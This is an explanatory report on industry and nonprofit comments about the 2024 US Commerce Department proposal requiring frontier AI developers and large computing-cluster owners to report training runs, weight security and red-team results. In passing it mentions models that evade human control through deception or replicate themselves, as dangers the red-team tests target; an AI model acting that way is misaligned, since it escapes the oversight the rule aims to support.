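# The Information Technology Industry Council's comments on the 2024 proposed US rule on AI reporting

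## The proposed rule and ITI's part in the consultation

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a Washington trade association of technology companies. In 2024 it commented on a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys the industries the military depends on. The rule would have required the developers of the largest AI models and the owners of the largest computing clusters to report to BIS every quarter. BIS published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024, and took comments until October 11. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

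### Where the rule came from

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on October 30, 2023. In section 4.2 he told the Secretary of Commerce to require two kinds of reports. The first would come from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to. These are, roughly, large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The companies would have to describe their training work, their protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their red-team testing (structured attempts to find flaws or dangerous capabilities). The second would come from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster, who would have to report its existence, location and total computing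 power.

An agency needs a statute to place such a duty on private companies. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the President various powers to keep American industry able to supply the national defense. Section 705 lets the President obtain reports and records from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as administering the Act requires, and expressly covers studies of what the industrial base can do. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS.

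BIS had long used section 705 to survey companies in a given industry about employment, supply chains, finances and production. Bullock's analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), described most of these surveys as one-off efforts that end in a long assessment document. BIS had done one on artificial intelligence in 1994. Its first step under Biden's order was also a single survey, which was mandatory and went out on January 26, 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The proposed rule would instead have required ongoing reporting with no end date. Companies that had completed the January survey would have had to report only additions and changes. BIS's press release announcing the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for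 Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the January survey a "pilot survey".

BIS gave four reasons for wanting the information and tied each to the defense industry, because that is what section 705 covers. The first was the supply of dual-use foundation models. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models to improve accuracy and maneuverability, and BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve them further. It wanted to know how many US companies were building such models, or had the hardware to do so, to judge whether the government should stimulate their development. The second reason was reliability. A model that behaves unpredictably inside military equipment can injure or kill people, so BIS wanted to see how developers trained and tested their models. The third was cybersecurity, because a hostile actor might disable or manipulate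 a model on which the military relied.

The last reason was that adversaries and non-state groups might use these models themselves. BIS therefore wanted the results of red-team tests for specific dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of exploitable software flaws, and a model's ability to replicate itself. This reads more like AI safety policy than an industrial survey, though it uses the vocabulary of one. Officials quoted in the press release also emphasized safety. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said the reports would help the government understand "the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems".

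Whether section 705 reaches that far was disputed from the day Biden signed the order. Several prominent Republican officials called the use of the Act unlawful. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued in its comment on the rule that the Act is an emergency statute, and that the government should not use it in ordinary times for purposes without a direct link to defense production. Bullock quotes President George H. W. Bush objecting in 1992 to peacetime collection of industrial data under the same section. Bullock nonetheless thought the legal case against the rule weak, because the Act does not restrict section 705 to time-limited surveys, Congress has widened its definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far removed from weapons, such as supplying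 California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. He added that a lawsuit would probably have to come from an AI developer with a duty to report, and none of those that had commented objected to mandatory reporting as such. His point about a lawsuit is a prediction and does not settle what the statute allows, but the lack of such objections explains why the consultation focused so much on the rule's details.

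### How the reporting would have worked

The proposed BIS rule would have added section 702.7 to title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", meaning a citizen, a permanent resident, an entity organized under US law (including its foreign branches), or an individual located in the United States. Such a person would have had to report if they engaged in either of two "applicable activities" or planned to do so within six months.

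- Conducting a training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations.
- Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

The two figures fit together. A cluster exactly at the second threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds to complete a run at the first, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters fall well short of their maximum, so a month is a more realistic figure. In other words, the cluster trigger picks out machines on which somebody could carry out a reportable training run in a matter of weeks, whether or not anybody intends to. (For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations. BIS planned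 a separate survey for those.)

Under the proposed rule, a company with applicable activities would notify BIS of them by email four times a year, on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, including any planned for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notification or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it, and another 14 days each time it was still incomplete. If BIS only wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days and could ask for more time.

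BIS's questions had to address four topics:

- training and development work on dual-use foundation models, under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how they protect them;
- the results of red-team testing, with whatever the company has done in response;
- other information bearing on the models' safety and reliability, or on risks to national security.

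The list was a minimum, since under the draft text the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. Bullock thought that phrase was what made the rule significant, because it otherwise required little more of companies than "an e-mail or two" every few months. BIS would choose the questions, could change them as the technology changed, and could enforce them with civil and criminal penalties. Oddly, all the specific items on the list concern models, although Biden's order also covered the location and computing power of clusters. BIS would presumably have asked cluster owners about these under the open-ended wording, but owners could not have known from the draft what else they would have to answer.

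A company that had filed a notification and then had no further activity to report would have had to email BIS an affirmation of that for each of the next seven quarters. After seven affirmations in a row, the duty would have lapsed until the company had a new activity. Under the regulatory text, a company that had never crossed a threshold would not have had to file anything. One passage in the preamble, read alone, suggests that every "covered U.S. person" without applicable activities would have to affirm that fact each quarter, which would have been absurd given how many people the term includes.

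To see how the dates interact, suppose the rule had been in force in 2025 and that on April 15 a developer was planning a single training run above 10^26 operations for September. The dates on which BIS writes to the developer are invented, because the draft set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | The developer notifies BIS of the run. This notice covers plans up to October 15, so September falls inside it. |
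| May 1 | BIS sends its questions. |
| May 31 | The 30 days for answering end. |
| June 10 | BIS tells the developer that one answer is incomplete. |
| June 24 | The 14 days for resubmitting end. |
| June 30 | BIS asks the developer to clarify another answer. |
| July 7 | The seven days for clarifying end, unless BIS grants an extension. |
| July 15 | The developer notifies BIS again, because the run still lies within the next six months. |
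| October 15 | The developer reports the run a third time, now as an activity of the quarter just ended. |
| January 15, 2026 to July 15, 2027 | The developer, which plans no further large runs, sends seven quarterly affirmations. |

One training run thus leads to ten filings over two years and three months, and BIS could send new questions after each of the three notifications. The third notification is based on the preamble, where BIS explained that reports would also cover the quarter just past; the regulatory text on timing mentions only planned activities. If the developer had scheduled the run for November, it could have left the run out of the April notice, and BIS would first have heard of it in July. A company that decided on April 16 to start a run in May would have had until July 15 to tell BIS, and the run might well be over by then. So the six-month look-ahead would have given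 BIS early warning only of work that companies planned well in advance.

Few companies would have had to report at first. In the Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The range included zero because, according to BIS, all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. BIS expected more companies to reach the thresholds as the technology advanced, but it also expected the Secretary of Commerce to update the thresholds, which might limit the number.

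### ITI and its members

ITI represents companies at nearly every stage of producing AI. Its *Response to OMB Request for Information on Deregulation* (2025), a letter to the White House budget office, describes the association's members as designers and makers of hardware, developers of software and services, and providers of digital infrastructure. Mike Flynn, a senior vice president at ITI, told the Senate Banking Committee in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026) that the association had 80 member companies, including chipmakers, "leading frontier AI labs", cloud providers and application developers. He also cited cybersecurity programs run by Anthropic and OpenAI as the work of ITI members. These descriptions reflect the membership in June 2026, which may have been different in the fall of 2024.

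ITI's members included both AI developers and owners of computing clusters, the two groups the rule covered. An AI lab planning a very large training run would have reported as a developer. A cloud provider building a data center for such runs would have reported as the owner of a cluster, even if it only rented the machines out. A company that did both would have reported under both triggers. Chipmakers would not have had to report their sales, but a customer who bought enough chips to assemble a large cluster would have had to report the cluster. But BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies in the country would have to report at the start, so most of ITI's members would have had no direct duty to report.

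They may still have had an interest in the outcome. Flynn told the senators that a regulation on AI models affects how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan data centers, which in turn affects the chip market. He was speaking about AI policy in general, not the 2024 proposal. His argument is plausible for rules that restrict what companies may build, but weaker for one that only requires them to report it, unless customers come to distrust a supplier that reports to the US government.

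That last concern had come up a few months earlier, over a different Commerce Department proposal, issued in January 2024, that would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report on large AI models trained on their services. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) published the joint letter that it, ITI and nine other associations sent in reply on April 29. The signatories warned that the reporting requirements for large AI models would undermine trust in American cloud providers. They asked the department to put those requirements in a separate rule and to consider limiting them to countries of concern. They also called the scheme unworkable, saying that cloud providers do not readily know how their customers train or secure their models.

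BIS's proposal of September 2024 largely avoided that practical objection, because each company would have reported only on its own training runs and clusters, not on its customers' work. The April letter is therefore a poor guide to what ITI thought of the later rule, though it shows that ITI was already interested in how the government collects information about large models.

In its filing on the BIS rule (docket BIS-2024-0047), ITI asked BIS to narrow the rule's definitions, require less frequent reporting, and strongly protect the information that companies would hand over. These requests correspond closely to the three subjects on which BIS had particularly wanted comments: the technical thresholds, the quarterly schedule, and the collection and storage of what it called "extremely sensitive" information. The docket page would not open and searches found no copy of the filing on ITI's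 website, so the requests are known only in outline, and the filing's date, signatory and general stance towards the rule are not established here.

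## Which models, clusters and companies should have to report

It is unclear which definitions ITI wanted BIS to narrow, but several in the draft were broader than BIS's own explanation of the rule. Other trade associations commented on the same wording, as did research and advocacy groups. Some wanted the wording tighter, while others thought the rule would miss too much.

### Training runs

BIS said in the preamble that it intended the requirements for dual-use foundation models, but the regulatory text covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. A developer would have had to notify BIS about a weather model or video generator that took that much computing to train, even if nobody could do serious harm with it. BIS would then have sent the developer questions about dual-use foundation models, though the developer might not have had any such models.

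Adding the words "dual-use foundation" to the trigger would have closed this gap, but that definition depends on a model's performance at dangerous tasks. BIS's examples are helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if safeguards keep users from these abilities. A developer planning a training run six months ahead cannot know how the finished model will perform, and one that would rather not report could assume that its model will not meet the definition. The number of operations is much easier to predict. The broad trigger also had a basis in section 4.2 of Biden's order, which extended the reporting duty to any model above 10^26 operations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, pointed this out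 in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024).

BIS defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task or style of behavior. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's giant model conducts only its own small run, far below the threshold, so the definition is less sweeping than it sounds. A harder problem is that the draft doesn't settle whether to add the stages of training together. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on a model's initial training and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The developer has to report if these count as a single run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but not if they count as two runs, because neither reaches the threshold alone. CCIA (2024), in its own comment on the rule,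 called the definition unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that would not count. Such a list would help, but BIS would still have had to explain how to add up the stages that do count.

Developers can also count operations in different ways, working from either the model's design or the hardware. For the usual kind of language model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the time they run. Developers have to estimate that share, and the total includes work lost to crashes unless they subtract it. Close to the threshold, a run could be reportable under one method but not the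 other.

CCIA asked for consistent guidance on measuring computing power and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. SIIA (2024), a trade association of software and information companies, wanted BIS to follow the same principles when deciding which models fell under the rule. BIS had itself specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so a company that counted it as one would have reported half the true figure. The request for a common method looks like the easiest of the industry's requests on scope to grant, because such a method need not make the rule narrower or wider, and BIS could not have compared companies' figures without one.

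BIS planned a separate survey, with a lower threshold, for models trained primarily on biological data, which raised a similar problem. The youth advocacy group Encode Justice, in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, asked what "primarily" meant. If it means more than half, the lower threshold applies to a model whose training data is 60% biological but not to one at 40%, even if the second model trains on twice as much data overall and therefore on a third more biological data. Encode Justice suggested that BIS set either an explicit percentage or a fixed quantity of biological data, and conceded that both have flaws.

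### Companies and people

The draft's definition of "company" includes any organized group of persons, and BIS gave academic institutions and research centers as examples. A trade association would gain little by asking BIS to narrow this definition, because the duty to report falls on a "covered U.S. person", and a university already qualifies as an entity organized under US law.

The inclusion of individuals is odder. A private citizen is unlikely to buy a cluster that large, but engineers do conduct training runs for their employers. If an engineer in California ran a very large training job for a foreign laboratory, the text, read literally, would have required the engineer and every colleague in the US who took part to notify BIS. BIS presumably wanted one notice per run and could easily have said so.

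The draft may have covered fewer foreign operations than BIS wanted. It included the foreign branches of American entities, which are legally part of their parent companies. A subsidiary incorporated in another country is a separate entity under foreign law, so the rule as written would not have required it to report its own training runs, even if an American company owned all of it. BIS also defined "knowledge", using the meaning from its export control rules, but never used the word in the reporting duties. BIS may once have considered limiting the duties to people who knew they were crossing a threshold.

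In another consultation, ITI did take a public position on how to divide responsibility between companies. The US AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had drafted guidance on managing the risks of dual-use foundation models. ITI asked for that guidance to address the roles, responsibilities and capabilities of the various actors in the AI value chain, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITI Offers Recommendations to Improve NIST Guidance on Dual-Use Foundation Model Risks*. The BIS draft left a similar question open. An AI lab that rents a cloud company's entire cluster conducts the training run, but it may also "come into possession" of the cluster during the lease. In that case, both companies would have had to report the same machines.

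### Computing clusters

Biden's order counted machines as one cluster if they sat in a single data center and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS proposed raising the speed to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the single data center requirement, so machines in neighboring buildings could count as one cluster if fast enough links joined them, directly or through other machines.

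The second part of the test is 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training in 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so roughly 100,000 of them would reach the threshold. But the H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and if those operations count, about 50,000 chips are enough. BIS did not specify a precision, though it did rule out "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that doubles the speeds chipmakers advertise. The phrase "for AI training" might limit the test to precisions that developers actually train with, but by 2024 some had begun to train partly in 8 bits. So the owner of 70,000 H100s could not have told from the draft whether it had to report. Precision matters less for the training threshold, which is a total number of operations and not a speed.

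At 40% of the theoretical maximum, a plausible figure for a large training run, the times to complete 10^26 operations are as follows.

| Theoretical maximum (operations per second) | H100 chips, counting 16-bit operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 (the proposed threshold) | about 100,000 | 29 days |
| 3 × 10^19 | about 30,000 | 96 days |
| 10^19 | about 10,000 | 289 days |

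A cluster well below the threshold could thus complete a reportable run in about three months. The Future of Life Institute made a similar point and suggested that 10^19 might be a better threshold, because it is the nearest power of ten to the capacity needed to finish such a run in one quarter. That somewhat overestimates what small clusters can do, since at realistic speeds a 10^19 cluster would take more than nine months. A threshold of about 3 × 10^19 fits the institute's reasoning better.

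The gap hardly matters for an American developer, because it would have to report the training run itself. But a foreign company that had no staff in the United States and rented 30,000 chips from an American owner would not be a covered U.S. person, and the owner's cluster would be too small to report. Only the Commerce Department's separate proposal on cloud customers, which ITI and CCIA had objected to in April, was aimed at such cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wanted cluster owners to give BIS information about customers who used less computing than the threshold, since some might be trying to avoid reporting.

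The proposed rule also left unclear what companies had to do after their first report. The order applied to anyone who possessed a large cluster, whereas the BIS text referred to "coming into possession" of one, which happens only once. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. CCIA asked the same about models and clusters that stayed in operation, and proposed that their owners only have to affirm that nothing had changed.

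### What BIS could ask

The definitions determine who has to report, but the burden of reporting depends just as much on the questions, and BIS could ask about more than its four listed topics. SIIA warned that collecting too much information could make it less useful to BIS, and asked BIS to request only what national security required. It also wanted companies to have room to explain. For example, developers apply some safety measures to the product built on a model rather than to the model itself, and a questionnaire about models alone would not cover these. CCIA asked for predictable surveys limited to essential data, and for an open consultation on the standard questionnaire.

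Several nonprofits wanted companies to report more information. MIRI proposed a fifth topic, the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters, which was the draft's most obvious omission. BIS would have asked owners about their chips, electricity use and planned expansions, and how much of each cluster's work was training. The Future of Life Institute wanted the raw data from red-team tests, because averages can hide the worst results. In its example, 100 biologists test how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon and find an average improvement of 10%, but ten of them find 20%. The nonprofit Palisade Research wanted companies to forecast when they or others would develop models with particular dangerous capabilities.

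METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such capabilities, proposed more modest changes. Its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) noted that BIS had named specific dangers, such as biological weapons and self-replication, in the preamble but not in the regulatory text on red-team results, and proposed adding them there. Under the proposed text, companies would report what they had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests". METR suggested "improve safety" instead, because better performance on a test of how well a model helps with a biological weapon would mean the model is more dangerous.

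METR and the trade associations wanted more definite questions for different reasons, but a company can prepare more easily for named tests than for questions BIS might add later. The open-ended clause is harder to judge, because it would have let BIS ask about dangers nobody had foreseen in 2024 without a new rulemaking, but no company could have estimated the cost of complying with it. CCIA's suggestion that BIS consult on the questionnaire and on later changes would have eased the companies' problem while leaving BIS free to add questions.

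### Whether computing power is the right test

The most basic objection to the thresholds came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that is easy to confuse with ITI. The center's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) called computing power a poor measure of risk, because some models that take enormous computing power to train are harmless, while a smaller, better model may be dangerous. The center wanted BIS to set performance thresholds and revise them as capabilities changed, in line with the AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, which recommended judging risk by what a model can do.

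MIRI saw many of the same problems. It listed ways to make a model more capable without much more training, such as giving it software tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers, as OpenAI had just done with its o1 model. But it thought training compute was the best measure available and that BIS should keep using it until a better one appeared. Encode Justice took nearly the same view and wanted BIS to revise the thresholds twice a year. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported computing power as an "interim and evolving threshold".

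The defenders are more convincing on the reporting of plans, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Center for Data Innovation's objection is much stronger for finished models, and a rule could use both tests. Palisade Research did not propose changing the computing thresholds in its five main recommendations, but it wanted companies to notify BIS separately of sudden gains in capability that posed imminent security risks. The Future of Life Institute asked for similar notification when a model showed unexpected dangerous abilities.

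People who accepted a computing threshold could still disagree about whether it should rise or fall over time. MIRI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.25 × 10^25, so BIS would have to cut the threshold to an eighth to keep covering equally capable models. BIS, however, expected that updating the thresholds might limit the number of companies that had to report, which implies raising them. The threshold has to rise as training runs grow if it is meant to single out the few leading developers, but it has to fall as methods improve if it is meant to mark a dangerous level of ability. BIS gave reasons of both kinds for the rule and did not say which would guide its updates.

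The Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. It argued that contributors often work informally and across borders, so it may be unclear who owns or possesses the model, and that a duty to track this could drive people away. The concern looks overstated at the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training at that scale takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, which in 2024 meant a large company had to supply them, and volunteers who later adapted the model would stay far below the threshold. The objection does hold for BIS's question about how a developer protects its model's weights, which makes little sense once the weights are public. BIS could have dropped that question for published models and kept the rest.

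The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, proposed the most extensive reporting, through a national chip registry. BIS would have recorded every large collection of advanced chips in the country, down to the individual processors. Chipmakers would have reported large sales and identified the buyers, cloud companies would have reported the type and number of their chips, and large buyers would have reported resales. Within a year, sellers would also have had to verify where their chips were. To do this, a computer sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The institute argued that chips are hard to copy but easy to resell, so a regulator who relies on the first buyer's report soon loses track of them. It conceded that some of the other hardware requirements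 it listed might exceed BIS's powers under the order.

These proposals reflect a disagreement about whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to burden the maker of a harmless one. MIRI hoped the information would help the government prevent or halt dangerous AI development, and for that purpose a few unnecessary reports hardly matter. SIIA worried that too heavy a burden would put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. Under the rule as BIS drafted it, missing a dangerous model seems the worse mistake, since so few companies would have had to report at the start. METR described the requirements as "thoughtfully limited in scope". A registry would have covered chip sellers, their larger customers and many more data centers, most of which would never train a dangerous model, so its supporters would have needed a much stronger case.

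## How often to report, and how the reports should be protected

### Quarterly, half-yearly or yearly

ITI wanted companies to report less often than every quarter. Which interval it proposed, and why, is unknown, but three other trade associations made the same request and gave their reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted one report a year because it thought BIS had not justified asking for four. CCIA and SIIA (2024) would have accepted one or two a year. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days to answer BIS's questions instead of 30. That would fit badly with a quarterly schedule, because a company that got its questions on May 1 would have until June 30 to answer, and its next notification would be due on July 15.

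BIS gave two brief reasons for quarterly reporting in the Federal Register notice. It wrote that quarterly notification would give the government timely information on the safety and security of large models and clusters, and that a regular schedule would help companies plan. The second reason supports any fixed schedule, so the case for quarterly reports depends on timeliness. BIS did not say what getting the information six months earlier would allow it to do.

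Still, a longer reporting interval would have left gaps in what BIS learned, because each notification covers plans for only the next six months. If BIS had kept that six-month window but required only one notification a year, on April 15, it would have had no warning of a training run that began between mid-October and the following April, even if the company had been planning the run for a year.

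| Interval between notifications | Warning of a run planned long in advance | Wait to hear of a run decided on and started just after a notification |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3 to 6 months | about 3 months |
| Six months | up to 6 months | about 6 months |
| One year | up to 6 months, or none if the run starts more than six months after the notification | about 12 months |

BIS could have closed the gap in a yearly schedule by asking for plans a year ahead, but MIRI pointed out that developers already struggle to know everything they will do in the next six months. MIRI considered quarterly notification about right and anything less frequent than every six months insufficient. The table supports that view. Notifications every six months would cover the whole year, though they may give as little as a day's warning. The Chamber's yearly schedule would have missed half of even the best-planned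 runs if they were spread evenly over the year.

Several groups thought that even quarterly notification was too slow for surprises. MIRI wanted companies to tell BIS promptly, for example within a business week, if they unexpectedly decided on a reportable run, partly because a lab could otherwise start a risky run right after filing its report. Two other groups wanted separate notices of dangerous new capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed a deadline of one week from discovery, and Palisade Research proposed five days. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also recommended reports outside the quarterly schedule.

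These groups proposed such reports in addition to the quarterly schedule, but the reports could have replaced part of it. If companies had to tell BIS about every new reportable run within a week of deciding on it, BIS would lose much less by moving to half-yearly reports. None of the three trade associations proposed this combination, although BIS had asked for alternatives that would still be timely. A duty to report new runs would also be fairly easy to follow, since a company knows when it has decided to start one. Surprising capabilities are harder to define. Chaudhry's version covers dual-use capabilities that one would not reasonably expect from the planned work, and two honest developers could disagree about whether the same test result qualifies.

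MIRI also wanted BIS to adjust the reporting interval over time, in proportion to the typical length of a large training run, and expected it might have to get shorter as AI systems began to contribute to AI research. Chaudhry wanted fuller quarterly reports. The first would describe all of a company's reportable activities and safety measures to date, and later ones would list changes. He argued that BIS could not judge a planned training run without knowing how well the company protected its existing models.

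### How much work the reports would have been

BIS estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 a quarter, roughly two weeks of work for one person.

All three trade associations called this estimate too low, and CCIA said it "vastly underestimates" the effort. The Chamber, which had surveyed its members, said reports would need contributions from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them, and forecast customers' demand for computing, as well as the lawyers who support them. If these five groups share 83 hours equally, each gets less than 17 hours a quarter to gather the information, have it checked, and answer any further questions from BIS. That looks far too little for a company's first report, since a careful description of how the company protects its model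 weights could take most of that time.

Later reports should have been easier. BIS said that companies with nothing new since their last report could send a simple notification saying so, and a developer that tests its models for dangerous capabilities will usually have written up the results for its own use. If BIS had accepted existing documents and kept its questions stable, the average might have come closer to its estimate after the first year. But BIS had not published the questions, so nobody could estimate the hours with much confidence, and none of the three associations offered a figure.

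The figure of 333 hours per company is uncertain because BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and did not say how many it had assumed in its estimate. If five companies shared the total of 5,000 hours, each would spend 1,000. The Chamber described 333 hours as the maximum that BIS expected per company, but it is the minimum if no more than 15 companies share the total. BIS also attributed the hours to "new respondents" without explaining whether these included companies that had answered its survey in January 2024.

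The Center for AI Policy said compliance costs are minimal compared with the cost of building large models. A rough calculation supports this. Even if BIS's estimate is ten times too low, a company would spend 3,333 hours a year on reporting, which would cost about $670,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time at 40% of the chip's maximum speed, or $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The reports would cost about half a percent of one such run. This also weakens SIIA's concern that the schedule would burden start-ups, since a start-up that can pay for a run of that size can probably afford to report it.

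The associations had a better argument about staff time. A developer cannot easily hire more people who understand its dangerous-capability tests, so filling in a questionnaire takes time away from testing. CCIA also mentioned the burden on BIS. Fifteen companies reporting every quarter could produce 60 sets of detailed answers a year, and timely information is of little use if BIS staff do not have time to read it.

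SIIA asked BIS to coordinate its requirements with those being developed abroad, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so that companies would not have to prepare different answers to similar questions. This could have saved some work without changing the reporting schedule.

### Why the reports would have needed protection

ITI also asked for strong protection of the reports, but its detailed requests on confidentiality, storage and sharing between agencies are unknown.

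The reports could have combined the locations of large clusters, the measures protecting model weights, and the results of red-team tests. The weights matter most to a thief, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Each company already keeps this information about itself, but BIS would have collected it from every leading American developer. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the whole collection could compare the companies' defenses and attack the weakest.

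MIRI, which wanted companies to report much more, agreed that leaks would be a serious danger to data centers. It compared some insights into AI algorithms with weapons designs and proposed three levels of confidentiality. The highest would cover algorithmic secrets, and probably the locations of model weights and cybersecurity details. Test results could go to selected agencies and trusted partners. Only general, low-risk information would have looser controls. But MIRI warned BIS not to accept the data's sensitivity as an excuse for insufficient reporting. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) cited the threat to proprietary business information among its reasons for opposing the rule altogether.

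There was good reason to doubt that the government could keep the reports safe. The law firm Hinckley Allen asked how the government would protect them from China after Chinese state hackers broke into American telephone networks and critical infrastructure in the Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon intrusions. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held information. The Commerce Department had a breach of its own in 2023, when Chinese hackers got into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce.

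After that, email was an odd choice for the quarterly notifications, which companies were to send to an ordinary departmental address. A competitor or a foreign government would like to know six months in advance that a company is planning an enormous training run, even if the notification contained no model weights or test results. CCIA wanted companies to have a safer way than email to submit the requested information. BIS had not settled how companies would send their detailed answers, and planned to give instructions along with its questions.

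SIIA said encrypting emailed reports might not help much, because if a company sends the password in a separate email, an intruder who can read the inbox gets both. SIIA suggested a portal like the one through which software suppliers send security attestations to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It also wanted BIS to store the data in an isolated environment, control access carefully and make the data hard to copy out. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. Supporters and critics largely agreed on how to protect the reports, and BIS could have adopted these suggestions without changing who had to report or how often.

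CCIA wanted the rule to describe BIS's security protocols. Companies could then have held BIS to them, but a detailed public description might help attackers, and BIS would have had to amend the regulation to change its methods. Setting minimum standards in the rule and giving companies the details privately would have largely avoided these drawbacks. Limiting data collection, as CCIA and SIIA wanted, would have been the most reliable protection, because hackers could not steal data from BIS that it had never collected.

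### What the law already protected

The law already provided much of the confidentiality that the trade associations wanted. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing or disclosing information obtained under the section if the President deems it confidential or the company supplying it asks for confidential treatment. A willful violation is a crime. BIS said that under its existing regulation, 15 CFR 702.3, it would treat everything companies submitted under the new rule as confidential and protect it under section 705(d).

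The one exception is that the President may permit disclosure after determining that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense. For example, if a developer's tests showed that its model could find flaws in the software of power stations, the President might decide that the power companies needed to know. Congress has defined "national defense" broadly, so the exception could cover much more than military emergencies. None of the three other groups, CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber, asked BIS to limit the exception.

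They focused instead on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which the public can request federal records. CCIA wanted the rule to state that the reports were exempt, the Chamber asked for an exemption, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether there would be one. FOIA already lets agencies withhold trade secrets, confidential commercial information, and records that another statute specifically protects. The reports would probably have qualified both as confidential business information and as records protected by another statute. BIS could not have added an exemption by regulation, because FOIA's exemptions come from Congress. The sentence CCIA wanted would have usefully told companies how BIS read the law, but it would not have bound a court.

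Section 705(d) offers much less protection against theft. It forbids officials to disclose the reports, but it sets no rules for how BIS stores them or when it deletes them. On these points, the associations were asking for protections that the statute did not already provide.

It was also unclear how widely BIS could share reports within the government. BIS surveys industry at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies, so it presumably shares at least its findings with them. But it did not say in its notice on the AI rule which agencies would see a developer's answers. MIRI wanted BIS to pass the results of dangerous-capability tests to the AI Safety Institute. IAPS asked for clear criteria on what to share with whom, and suggested that BIS tag groups of reports for particular recipients for a limited time. It went further and proposed that BIS become a clearing house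 that would sort safety and security reports before passing them on.

Every additional recipient could leak the information. But BIS specializes in export controls and industrial surveys, so it would need help judging whether a model's answers about a virus are dangerous. Sharing selected test results while keeping cluster locations and security measures inside BIS seems a reasonable compromise, and MIRI's three levels come close to it.

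Keeping the reports confidential would not have stopped BIS from using them to regulate the companies. Hinckley Allen noted that BIS might use information from the surveys to develop future export controls. A developer that reported a dangerous ability could have given BIS a reason to restrict its sales abroad, and so might have been tempted to play down its test results.

### Relying on the companies' word

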